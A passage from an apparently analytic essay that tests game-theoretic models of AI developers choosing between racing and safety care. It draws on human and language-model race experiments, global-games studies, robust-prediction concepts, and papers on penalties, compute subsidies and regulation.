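A rational firm can behave like a never-stopping type, as any developer with θ below 4 does in the two-developer game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with a low safety value would give the disaster less weight, which has the same effect on its choices as a lower hazard. With α = 0.5, a firm that acted as if the hazard were below 0.5 would keep racing after its rival had stopped.

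Such a firm might still stop first. Suppose it acts as if the hazard were 0.45 and expects its rival to race until the rival hears of a stop. At ω = 0.5, racing forever is worth 3.33 to the firm, while stopping and causing the rival to stop is worth 4.62. It prefers the endless race only when it acts as if the hazard were below 0.35. A developer with a low safety value can therefore be willing to stop first even if it would not follow a rival that stopped, unlike a never-stopping type, which by definition would not stop first.

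If a developer's type depends on its payoffs, a regulator can also change it. A penalty for racing, or liability that made a disaster more costly to the firm, could lead a developer to follow when it otherwise would not. No penalty would affect a developer that races regardless of its payoffs. As long as nobody stops, the forecast is the same for both types, but a policy that works on one may not work on the other.

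Safety values also have more than two possible levels. A firm that acts as if the hazard were 0.6 will follow a rival that stops, but it will go first only if p is at least 38 per cent, and will stop at an agreed moment only if p is at least 45 per cent. Suppose 5 per cent of firms give the disaster its full weight, 5 per cent act as if the hazard were 0.6, and the rest never stop. The less concerned group would keep racing until it learned that a rival had stopped. A fully concerned firm would then gain, on average, 0.33 from stopping against the firms that stop or follow, and lose 0.39 against those that never stop, so it would race too. An analyst who counted the first two groups together as rational would set p at 10 per cent and wrongly conclude that they could stop together.

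## Comparing predictions with how people and AI models play

The predictions so far treat the payoffs as uncertain but assume that players reason well about them. In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs, so the open question is how people choose.

### A race between paid volunteers

In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published an experiment of this kind, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran one of two companies in a race. In every round each company chose Safe, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned it 1.4 points more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and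 tied companies shared the prize.

Only a company that won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that participants would play more safely at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60, and that how much risk they took in a separate gamble would affect their play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other groups.

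| Maximum risk | Equilibria if companies are always safe or always unsafe | Equilibria with two copying strategies added | Unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All unsafe | All unsafe | 64.0% |
| 60% | All safe, or all unsafe | All unsafe | 55.8% |
| 90% | All safe, or all unsafe | All safe, if both copy | 56.4% |

With only the two fixed policies, the game has two strict equilibria at both 60 and 90 per cent, so the refinements' predictions can be compared with the results. Two safe companies average 59 points each. At 60 per cent, a lone unsafe company averages 48.6 points, two unsafe companies average 27.2 each, and a lone safe company averages 5.4. A company should therefore be safe only if it is at least 68 per cent sure that its rival will be. At 90 per cent, the average falls to 12.2 for a lone unsafe company and 6.8 for each of two unsafe companies, so a company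 needs to be only 3 per cent sure. Risk dominance therefore selects Unsafe at 60 per cent and Safe at 90 per cent. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that pays both companies most, which is mutual safety at both levels. Participants chose Unsafe a little more than half the time at both levels, which fits neither rule.

### How the list of strategies changes the prediction

Fernández Domingos and Han also analyse the game with two further strategies that copy the opponent's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these added, Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A company that is unsafe in the first round and then copies an always-safe rival stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, it averages about 97 points, compared with 59 for mutual safety.

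At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to start safe and then copy each other. Always Unsafe is not an equilibrium because a company facing an always-unsafe rival does better by starting safe and then copying it. That company finishes half a step behind but never faces the setback, and averages 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 if it were also always unsafe.

Participants could use strategies other than these four. Suppose a company facing the same payoffs is safe for four rounds and unsafe from the fifth. It ends half a step ahead of a rival that starts safe and copies, and at 90 per cent it averages about 64 points. Mutual copying is therefore not an equilibrium either once companies can time their unsafe choices. Each longer list of strategies removed the careful equilibrium that the shorter list had allowed, even though the payoffs were the same. An analyst who models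 a real race with two fixed policies could likewise find an equilibrium that disappears when more strategies are allowed, even with perfectly measured payoffs.

### What participants responded to

In an unplanned analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Among participants who had just chosen the safe option, the odds of switching to the unsafe one were about 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it. In the planned regression, which accounts for some pairs being more unsafe than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

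The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both companies had just been safe, the one that was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis included first-round choices (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 without them). Among participants who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

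### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study by Pham and colleagues, tested seven language models in this race. Each model played against itself, producing 60 records of play. The table compares five of the models with people and with an evolutionary version of the four-strategy game, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The human figures leave out the first round.

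| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

None of these five models shows the sharp switch that the evolutionary model predicts between 60 and 90 per cent. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe 22 and 33 per cent of the time respectively in the first five rounds. Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. If a third of its races were at each level, it must also have been mostly safe at 60 per cent. It would then have played the payoff-dominant equilibrium of the two-strategy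 game at every level, but one model out of seven is little support for a refinement.

GPT-5.4 nano comes closest to the human average, but players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each record into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas every Opus 5 record fit one of two patterns and 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano records fit one of three.

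Wording affected some models more than payoffs did. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, GPT-5.4 nano's rate of unsafe choices rose by 98 percentage points. Changing the maximum risk moved it by at most about 8 points. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with unsafe play. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the researchers measured a trait in people but gave the models an instruction.

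It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. If a model cannot calculate the payoffs, its choices cannot test a theory about how players respond to them. The seven may do better, but five of them are also small or fast versions of larger systems.

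*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models cooperate surprisingly often in the prisoner's dilemma but do worse in a coordination game where the players prefer different outcomes. They coordinated significantly better when the prompt asked them to predict the other player's move first. Their play in such games therefore depends partly on being asked for a prediction that the theory assumes players make unprompted. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to study questions in international relations, does not claim that their behaviour mirrors that of human decision-makers or states.

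### Do people use the cutoffs that global games predict?

The theory of global games predicts that small private errors lead players to switch actions at one particular cutoff. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared this prediction with how students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), gives the details.

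The 345 students played in groups of fifteen, and each chose between A and B. A paid a fixed 20 or 50. B paid Y, a random amount between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and otherwise nothing. The higher Y was, the fewer players had to choose B for it to pay. In the main version, B needed nine players at Y = 44 and five at Y = 60. Everybody saw Y in about half the sessions, while in the others each student saw only a private number within 10 of Y.

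B resembles Careful at θ = 5, because it pays best if others choose it too and badly if they do not. About 92 per cent of the strategies of first-time players were consistent with a sensible cutoff, with A chosen below it and B above. The averages for the main version were:

| Value of Y above which players choose B | A pays 20 | A pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | 20 | 50 |
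| Students who all saw Y | 37.8 | 52.6 |
| Students with private numbers | 42.0 | 57.0 |
| Global-game prediction with private numbers | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Global-game prediction as private errors vanish | 44.0 | 64.0 |

When students saw private numbers and A paid 20, the predicted cutoff was almost exactly right. When A paid 50, they chose B even with numbers well below the predicted cutoff. When all students saw Y, cutoffs were lower still, and close to the payoff-dominant cutoff when A paid 50. The theory was more accurate about the direction of changes, correctly predicting that cutoffs would rise when A paid more and when B needed more players.

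Public information allows several equilibria in theory, but play was still consistent within nearly every group, with a clear cutoff in Y separating B's success from failure. Public information lowered this cutoff by only about 2.5. The cutoff varied across groups, from about 33 to 48 with public information and a fixed payment of 20. Experience had a larger effect than information. When A paid 20, groups that had already played with a payment of 50 had cutoffs about 5 lower than groups that had not.

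If people treated the two-developer game in the same way, they would start to take care at a value of θ between 4 (the payoff-dominant cutoff) and 16/3 (the global-game cutoff). A developer with θ = 5 might then take care where the global-game theory predicts rushing, especially if the payoffs were public.

Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2025), in *When less information is good enough*, also compared public and private signals. They used a stag hunt, a game in which one equilibrium pays everybody more (the payoff-dominant one) and the other is less risky (the risk-dominant one). Play approached the payoff-dominant equilibrium with both kinds of signal, although the theory predicts the risk-dominant one when signals are private. They suspect this result came more from peculiarities of their design than from payoff dominance being the better rule.

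People are unlikely to reach a global-game cutoff by the theory's reasoning. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people did not get beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the two-developer game with private errors, three rounds of removing dominated strategies do not determine a developer's choice for estimates between about 4.33 and 7.56, a range that includes the predicted cutoff of 16/3.

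Morris and Shin's shortcut, which treats every possible split of the other players' choices as equally likely, is simpler than the global-game prediction and gives the same answer when players are identical. *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024) separated the two by giving players different payoffs. The global-game prediction then did poorly and got the direction of some changes wrong. The shortcut predicted individual choices better.

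The global-game method and the simpler rule can give different predictions for AI developers, which are unlikely to value safety equally. Suppose one developer has θ = 5, the other has θ = 6, and both know it. Mutual care is risk-dominant for the pair, so the global-game method predicts that both take care. Under the simpler rule, each developer treats its rival's choice as a coin toss, so the one with θ = 5 rushes and the one with θ = 6 takes care. If Heinemann's finding carries over to two players, the simpler rule gives the better prediction.

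### From stated payoffs to a developer's own

These experiments test how people reason in a game when the experimenter has told them the payoffs, but they don't measure any developer's safety value. An analyst could conclude from them that developers would start to take care at about θ = 4.7 rather than 16/3, but would still not know whether a particular company's θ is 4.5 or 5.

Even in a laboratory, the experimenter controls only the monetary payoffs. In the race with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe was the better policy against either fixed strategy, yet participants chose Safe 36 per cent of the time. They may have misjudged the game or disliked choosing an action called Unsafe. A setback in the race hurt only the company that suffered it, so a participant, unlike a developer in the two-developer game, had no reason to fear a disaster caused by the rival.

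*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) infers payoffs from behaviour, using data on coups to estimate how much citizens want to overthrow a government and how strong the government is. The method relies on the single cutoff equilibrium of a global game to connect payoffs with events, so it assumes the selection rule that the laboratory studies test. It also needs data on many comparable events, but leading AI developers have faced a decision about whether to slow down together only a few times.

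## Stating predictions and policies that survive payoff doubts

An analyst who cannot tell whether a company's θ is 4.5 or 5 can still forecast by listing everything that might happen at either value. If the developers have common knowledge of θ and the analyst places it between 8.5 and 9, care is the only action on the list. If the analyst's range includes any value from 4 to 8, which the public record allows, the list contains both actions.

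### Forecasts that allow for anything the developers might know

Such lists are harder to draw up when developers have private information about each other. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, point out that this information is in the players' minds and often cannot be observed. They therefore ask which outcomes could arise in equilibrium under any private information at all.

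Bayes correlated equilibrium can be described using an imaginary mediator who knows everyone's payoffs and privately recommends an action to each player. A joint distribution of payoffs and actions is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if the payoffs occur with their assumed probabilities and no player would gain by disobeying its recommendation. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, show that these distributions are exactly the equilibrium outcomes that can occur when players know at least what the analyst has specified. The analyst can therefore check one set of inequalities instead of examining every possible pattern of information.

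When both developers know that θ is 5, the inequalities require only that they choose different actions at most 48 per cent of the time, which is how often they do so when both randomise. Mutual care and mutual rushing can each still have any probability from 0 to 1.

The set is more informative when some developers are committed to care. Suppose each developer independently has θ = 9 with probability 0.7 and θ = 5 otherwise, and knows its own value. A developer with θ = 9 always takes care. A developer with θ = 5 therefore expects care with probability at least 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 it needs to take care itself, so everybody takes care in the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

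Now suppose that in 25 of every 100 encounters, a developer with θ = 5 receives a private tip that its rival has θ = 9. In the other 75, the rival has θ = 9 in 45 and θ = 5 in 30. If developers with θ = 5 rush whenever they have no tip, each one without a tip expects its rival to be careful with probability 45/75 = 0.6, and rushing is a best response. Because tips are reassuring, a developer that doesn't receive one becomes more suspicious. No other pattern of information produces more rushing, because rushing is a best response only if a developer expects to meet at most 1.5 careful rivals for every rushing one.

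The table shows how often a developer with θ = 5 takes care. The highest possible figure is 100 per cent in every case.

| Share of developers with θ = 9 | Equilibrium if each knows only its own θ | Lowest figure if they may know more | Lowest figure if both certainly know both values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0%, 20% or 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The last column illustrates a general result from the 2016 paper that the set of possible outcomes is smaller when the analyst can be sure that players know more. Evidence about what laboratories have learned about each other can therefore narrow a forecast even if it adds no information about their payoffs.

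Evidence about timing can help too. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) assumes that players still do not want to change their actions after observing the outcome. It obtains substantially tighter results in its empirical application. At θ = 5, this assumption would rule out every outcome in which one developer takes care and the other rushes, but mutual care and mutual rushing would both remain possible.

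### Dropping the probabilities

Bayes correlated equilibrium still requires a common prior, which rival laboratories may not share. In *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, Bergemann and Morris (2017) specify only what each player considers possible. The analyst removes actions round by round, as in rationalizability, but allows each player any belief about the types it considers possible.

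In the example above, both actions survive for a developer with θ = 5, even if 90 per cent of rivals have θ = 9. The developer considers it possible that its rival has θ = 5 and is rushing, and the method allows it to be certain of this. Both actions also survive in the email game at θ = 5, where only rushing survived under exact probabilities. The email game's contagion does not affect the forecast because the forecast rules out so little. Bergemann and Morris call the concept "very permissive".

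Public knowledge about one developer can narrow the set considerably. Suppose everybody knows that B's θ is above 8 and A's is between 4.5 and 7.5. B takes care whatever it believes. A knows this, so A takes care too. Establishing that one large developer would take care even if the other did not therefore helps the analyst more than measuring both developers a little better within the middle range, where both actions would survive anyway.

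### Claims about direction

Even when the set of outcomes is wide, an analyst may be able to say how it moves. In 1990 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved a theorem about games in which one player's higher action encourages higher actions by the others. For games of care and speed, it has three main conditions:

- The analyst can order each developer's actions from less to more careful.
- Greater care by a rival never reduces a developer's gain from taking more care.
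- The change in payoffs never reduces that gain either, whatever the rival does.

The general theorem also requires bounded actions and suitably continuous payoffs, and any finite payoff table meets both conditions. If a developer chooses several things at once, such as safety spending and a release date, the theorem also requires that more care in one not make care in another less attractive.

Under these conditions the game has a most careful and a least careful equilibrium, and all rationalizable actions lie between them. The change in payoffs makes each of these equilibria more careful or leaves it unchanged.

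The two-developer game meets the conditions because care is worth more against a careful rival than against a rushing one, and the value of care rises with θ in both cases. The most careful equilibrium changes from mutual rushing to mutual care at θ = 4, and the least careful one does so just above θ = 8. Raising θ therefore never removes the mutual-care equilibrium or creates a mutual-rushing one.

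A higher θ does not necessarily make care more likely. The developers might take care at θ = 5 but rush at θ = 6 because their expectations had changed.

The second condition fails if one careful developer is enough to prevent disaster. Suppose disaster can happen only if both developers rush, and then has probability 3/4. Taking care lowers a developer's payoff by 2 if its rival is careful and changes it by 3θ/4 − 2 if its rival rushes. If A has θ = 2, it always rushes, so B, with θ = 5, takes care. If A's θ rises to 5, a new equilibrium appears in which A takes care and B rushes. One company could therefore become less careful because the other became more concerned about disaster.

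Behaviour alone may not reveal whether the condition holds. In the games that Bergemann and Morris (2013) study, an analyst who places no restriction on what players know cannot tell from their actions whether one player's action encourages or discourages the others'. The analyst also needs evidence about what the players knew when they acted. More encouragingly, the average action in these games is the same under every pattern of information, although the correlation between players' actions varies.

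### The price of a dependable penalty

A penalty for rushing can make developers' choices depend less on what they expect their rivals to do. At θ = 5, mutual care is an equilibrium even without a penalty. If a regulator subtracts a penalty t from a developer's payoff whenever it rushes, taking care rather than rushing gains the developer 0.5 + t against a careful rival and t − 0.75 against a rushing one. The developer then takes care if it believes the probability that its rival will take care is at least 0.6 − 0.8t.

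A penalty above 0.125 lowers this probability below 1/2, which makes Careful risk-dominant. A penalty above 0.75 makes Careful dominant.

| Penalty at θ = 5 | Confidence needed in the rival | What mutual care withstands | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | An independent chance of up to 40% that the rival rushes | Tiny doubts about beliefs, as in the email game |
| 0.2 | 44% | Any sufficiently small doubt about payoffs, if the developers share a prior | Mutual expectations of rushing, or different priors |
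| 0.8 | None | Any belief about the rival | A lower θ, or doubt that the regulator will collect |

A penalty just above 0.125 gives little practical protection. At 0.13, with a 1 per cent chance of different payoffs, Kajii and Morris's result guarantees an equilibrium in which both developers take care at least 37 per cent of the time. At 0.2, the guarantee rises to 95 per cent. But at any penalty below 0.75, both developers may still rush if each expects the other to.

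The calculations so far suppose that the regulator knows θ. At other values, it needs a penalty above the following levels.

| θ | For mutual care to be a strict equilibrium | For Careful to be risk-dominant | For Careful to be dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | None needed | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 6 | None needed | None needed | 0.5 |

The formulas behind the columns are 2 − θ/2, 2 − 3θ/8 and 2 − θ/4. A regulator that is sure only that θ is at least 4 can make care dominant with a penalty just above 1. A regulator that knows only that θ is not negative needs a penalty just above 2, which is the entire market advantage of rushing. It would then have to measure that advantage instead of the companies' motives, and the advantage is probably easier to measure.

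If a developer thinks it has an even chance of escaping detection, the fine must be twice as large as it would be if detection were certain. A penalty above the dominance level still makes an ordinary developer take care when facing a rival that never stops, but the chance of avoiding disaster is then only 1/2.

The regulator could penalise only one developer. At θ = 5, a penalty of 0.8 on A makes A take care, and B then prefers to take care without a penalty. This works only if B is at least 60 per cent confident that A faces the penalty and will respond to it. Penalising both developers would remove this dependence on beliefs.

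### Cheaper computing power

Published policy results depend on payoffs in similar ways. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether subsidising computing power makes AI development safer. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one.

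The direction of the effect depends on three exponents. Safety scales with the computing power spent on it with exponent α, and performance does so with exponent β. The third exponent, γ, measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of not causing a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − βγ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling all spending raises these odds by 19 per cent if γ is 0.5 and lowers them by 16 per cent if γ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive computing power improves safety if and only if γ is above α/β. An analyst who recommends a general subsidy therefore assumes that γ is below that ratio. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales than on how performance does.

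They also ask which developer to subsidise when the two disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, it is better to subsidise the developer that thinks safety is expensive. This result fails if every developer can cause a disaster, as in the two-developer game, and a smaller disagreement can reverse it.

Which developer to subsidise also depends on what "safety-conscious" means. If it means that a developer would lose more in a disaster, which is closer to having a high θ, subsidising its less concerned rival is often better. Subsidising the concerned developer makes the rival cut corners to keep up, whereas subsidising the rival gives it a lead that lets it put more into safety, and the concerned developer then gives up less safety to compete.

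Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. Their program starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each developer's choice with its best response. They report rarely finding several equilibria. But in a game like the two-developer game at θ = 5, such a program would return either mutual care or mutual rushing, depending on the guess. If only one developer takes care in the guess, the program would swap the two developers' choices forever. The model also assumes that each developer knows exactly what the other believes.

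### Weak safety rules

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that brings a system to some level of safety and a specialist that then adapts it and may make it safer. The two share the revenue, which is higher for safer systems. A minimum standard that applies only to the specialist can reduce safety, because the general-purpose developer can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard.

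Suppose a general-purpose developer and a specialist evenly split revenue equal to the final safety level, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a 0.49 standard. The general-purpose developer then adds nothing and earns 0.245. The specialist adds all 0.49 and earns only 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market and earning nothing. Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so a standard of 0.38 would lower safety from 0.5 to 0.38.

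The result holds even if the specialist's costs are uncertain. At a standard of 0.49, the specialist would leave if its costs were 3 per cent higher than expected, and neither it nor the general-purpose developer would earn anything. The general-purpose developer could prevent this at little cost by adding 0.05 itself. The specialist would then stay even if its costs were 25 per cent higher, and the general-purpose developer would still earn about 0.24.

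The assumption that the specialist has no better alternative matters more. If the specialist could earn 0.1875 elsewhere, the general-purpose developer would have to keep investing to retain it. With revenue split evenly, the developer would then gain nothing from exploiting a weak standard, and safety would stay at 0.5. The effect also disappears if one side takes all the revenue.

The paper's remedy depends less on these details. A standard at or above the unregulated safety level cannot backfire while both developers stay in the market. Setting standards for both can even benefit both. If the general-purpose developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1, each earns 0.25, more than without regulation, because neither can leave the safety work to the other.

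### A fee and a fixed limit

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who must set policy without knowing what a single developer will learn about the safety of its technology. The developer learns this privately during development. The policy with the best worst-case result combines a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development, and a limit on how far development may go.

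Because it faces no further tax, the developer still responds to bad news. The model assumes that the developer always wants at least as much development as the regulator does, so whenever the developer wants to stop, the regulator does too. The limit protects against a developer that is only slightly optimistic. Without a limit, in the worst case, each stage that passes without disaster makes the developer just confident enough to continue when the regulator would have stopped.

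For example, suppose the technology is 60 per cent likely to be safe. The developer gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful, for an expected gain of 0.2 per unit. The regulator has the same payoff, except that it loses a further 0.1l² from l units of a harmful technology. Without new information, the developer would continue indefinitely, while the regulator, leaving fees aside, would want to stop at 2.5 units. The best policy maximises their combined payoff, which gives a limit of 5 units and a fee of 1.

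Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a policy of this form remains optimal if the regulator is also unsure of the developer's payoffs. The specific limit and fee are less robust. In the example, if the developer's expected gain per unit might be as low as 0.1, the limit falls to 3.75 and the fee to 0.375. If the regulator put no value on the fee revenue, the limit would be 2.5.

The advice would change if the developer wanted less development than the regulator, for instance because most of the benefits went to other people. The developer might then stop too early, and the regulator might need to subsidise further work. The model also has no rival developers. Competition would probably strengthen a developer's wish to continue, which fits the assumption that it wants more development than the regulator, but a limit on one developer would not bind a competitor in another country. In the two-developer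 game, if one developer is forced to take care, the other follows only if its θ is at least 4.

### A checklist for published models

An analyst can apply these tests to a published model in roughly this order:

1. Vary each unmeasured payoff over its plausible range, and record where equilibria appear or disappear.
2. Look for every equilibrium. If the paper used a numerical solver, run it from careful and from reckless starting points.
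3. Calculate how confident each developer must be in its rivals for each equilibrium to hold.
4. Add a rare type that undermines the result, then one that supports it, and ask which is more plausible.
5. Change what the developers know about each other, including what each knows that the others know.
6. Before accepting a claim about direction, check that one developer's care encourages the others' throughout the range.
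7. For a policy, find the payoff assumption that reverses the advice, and the strength at which the policy works whatever developers believe about their rivals.
8. Report all the outcomes that remain. If every outcome remains, say that the model makes no prediction.
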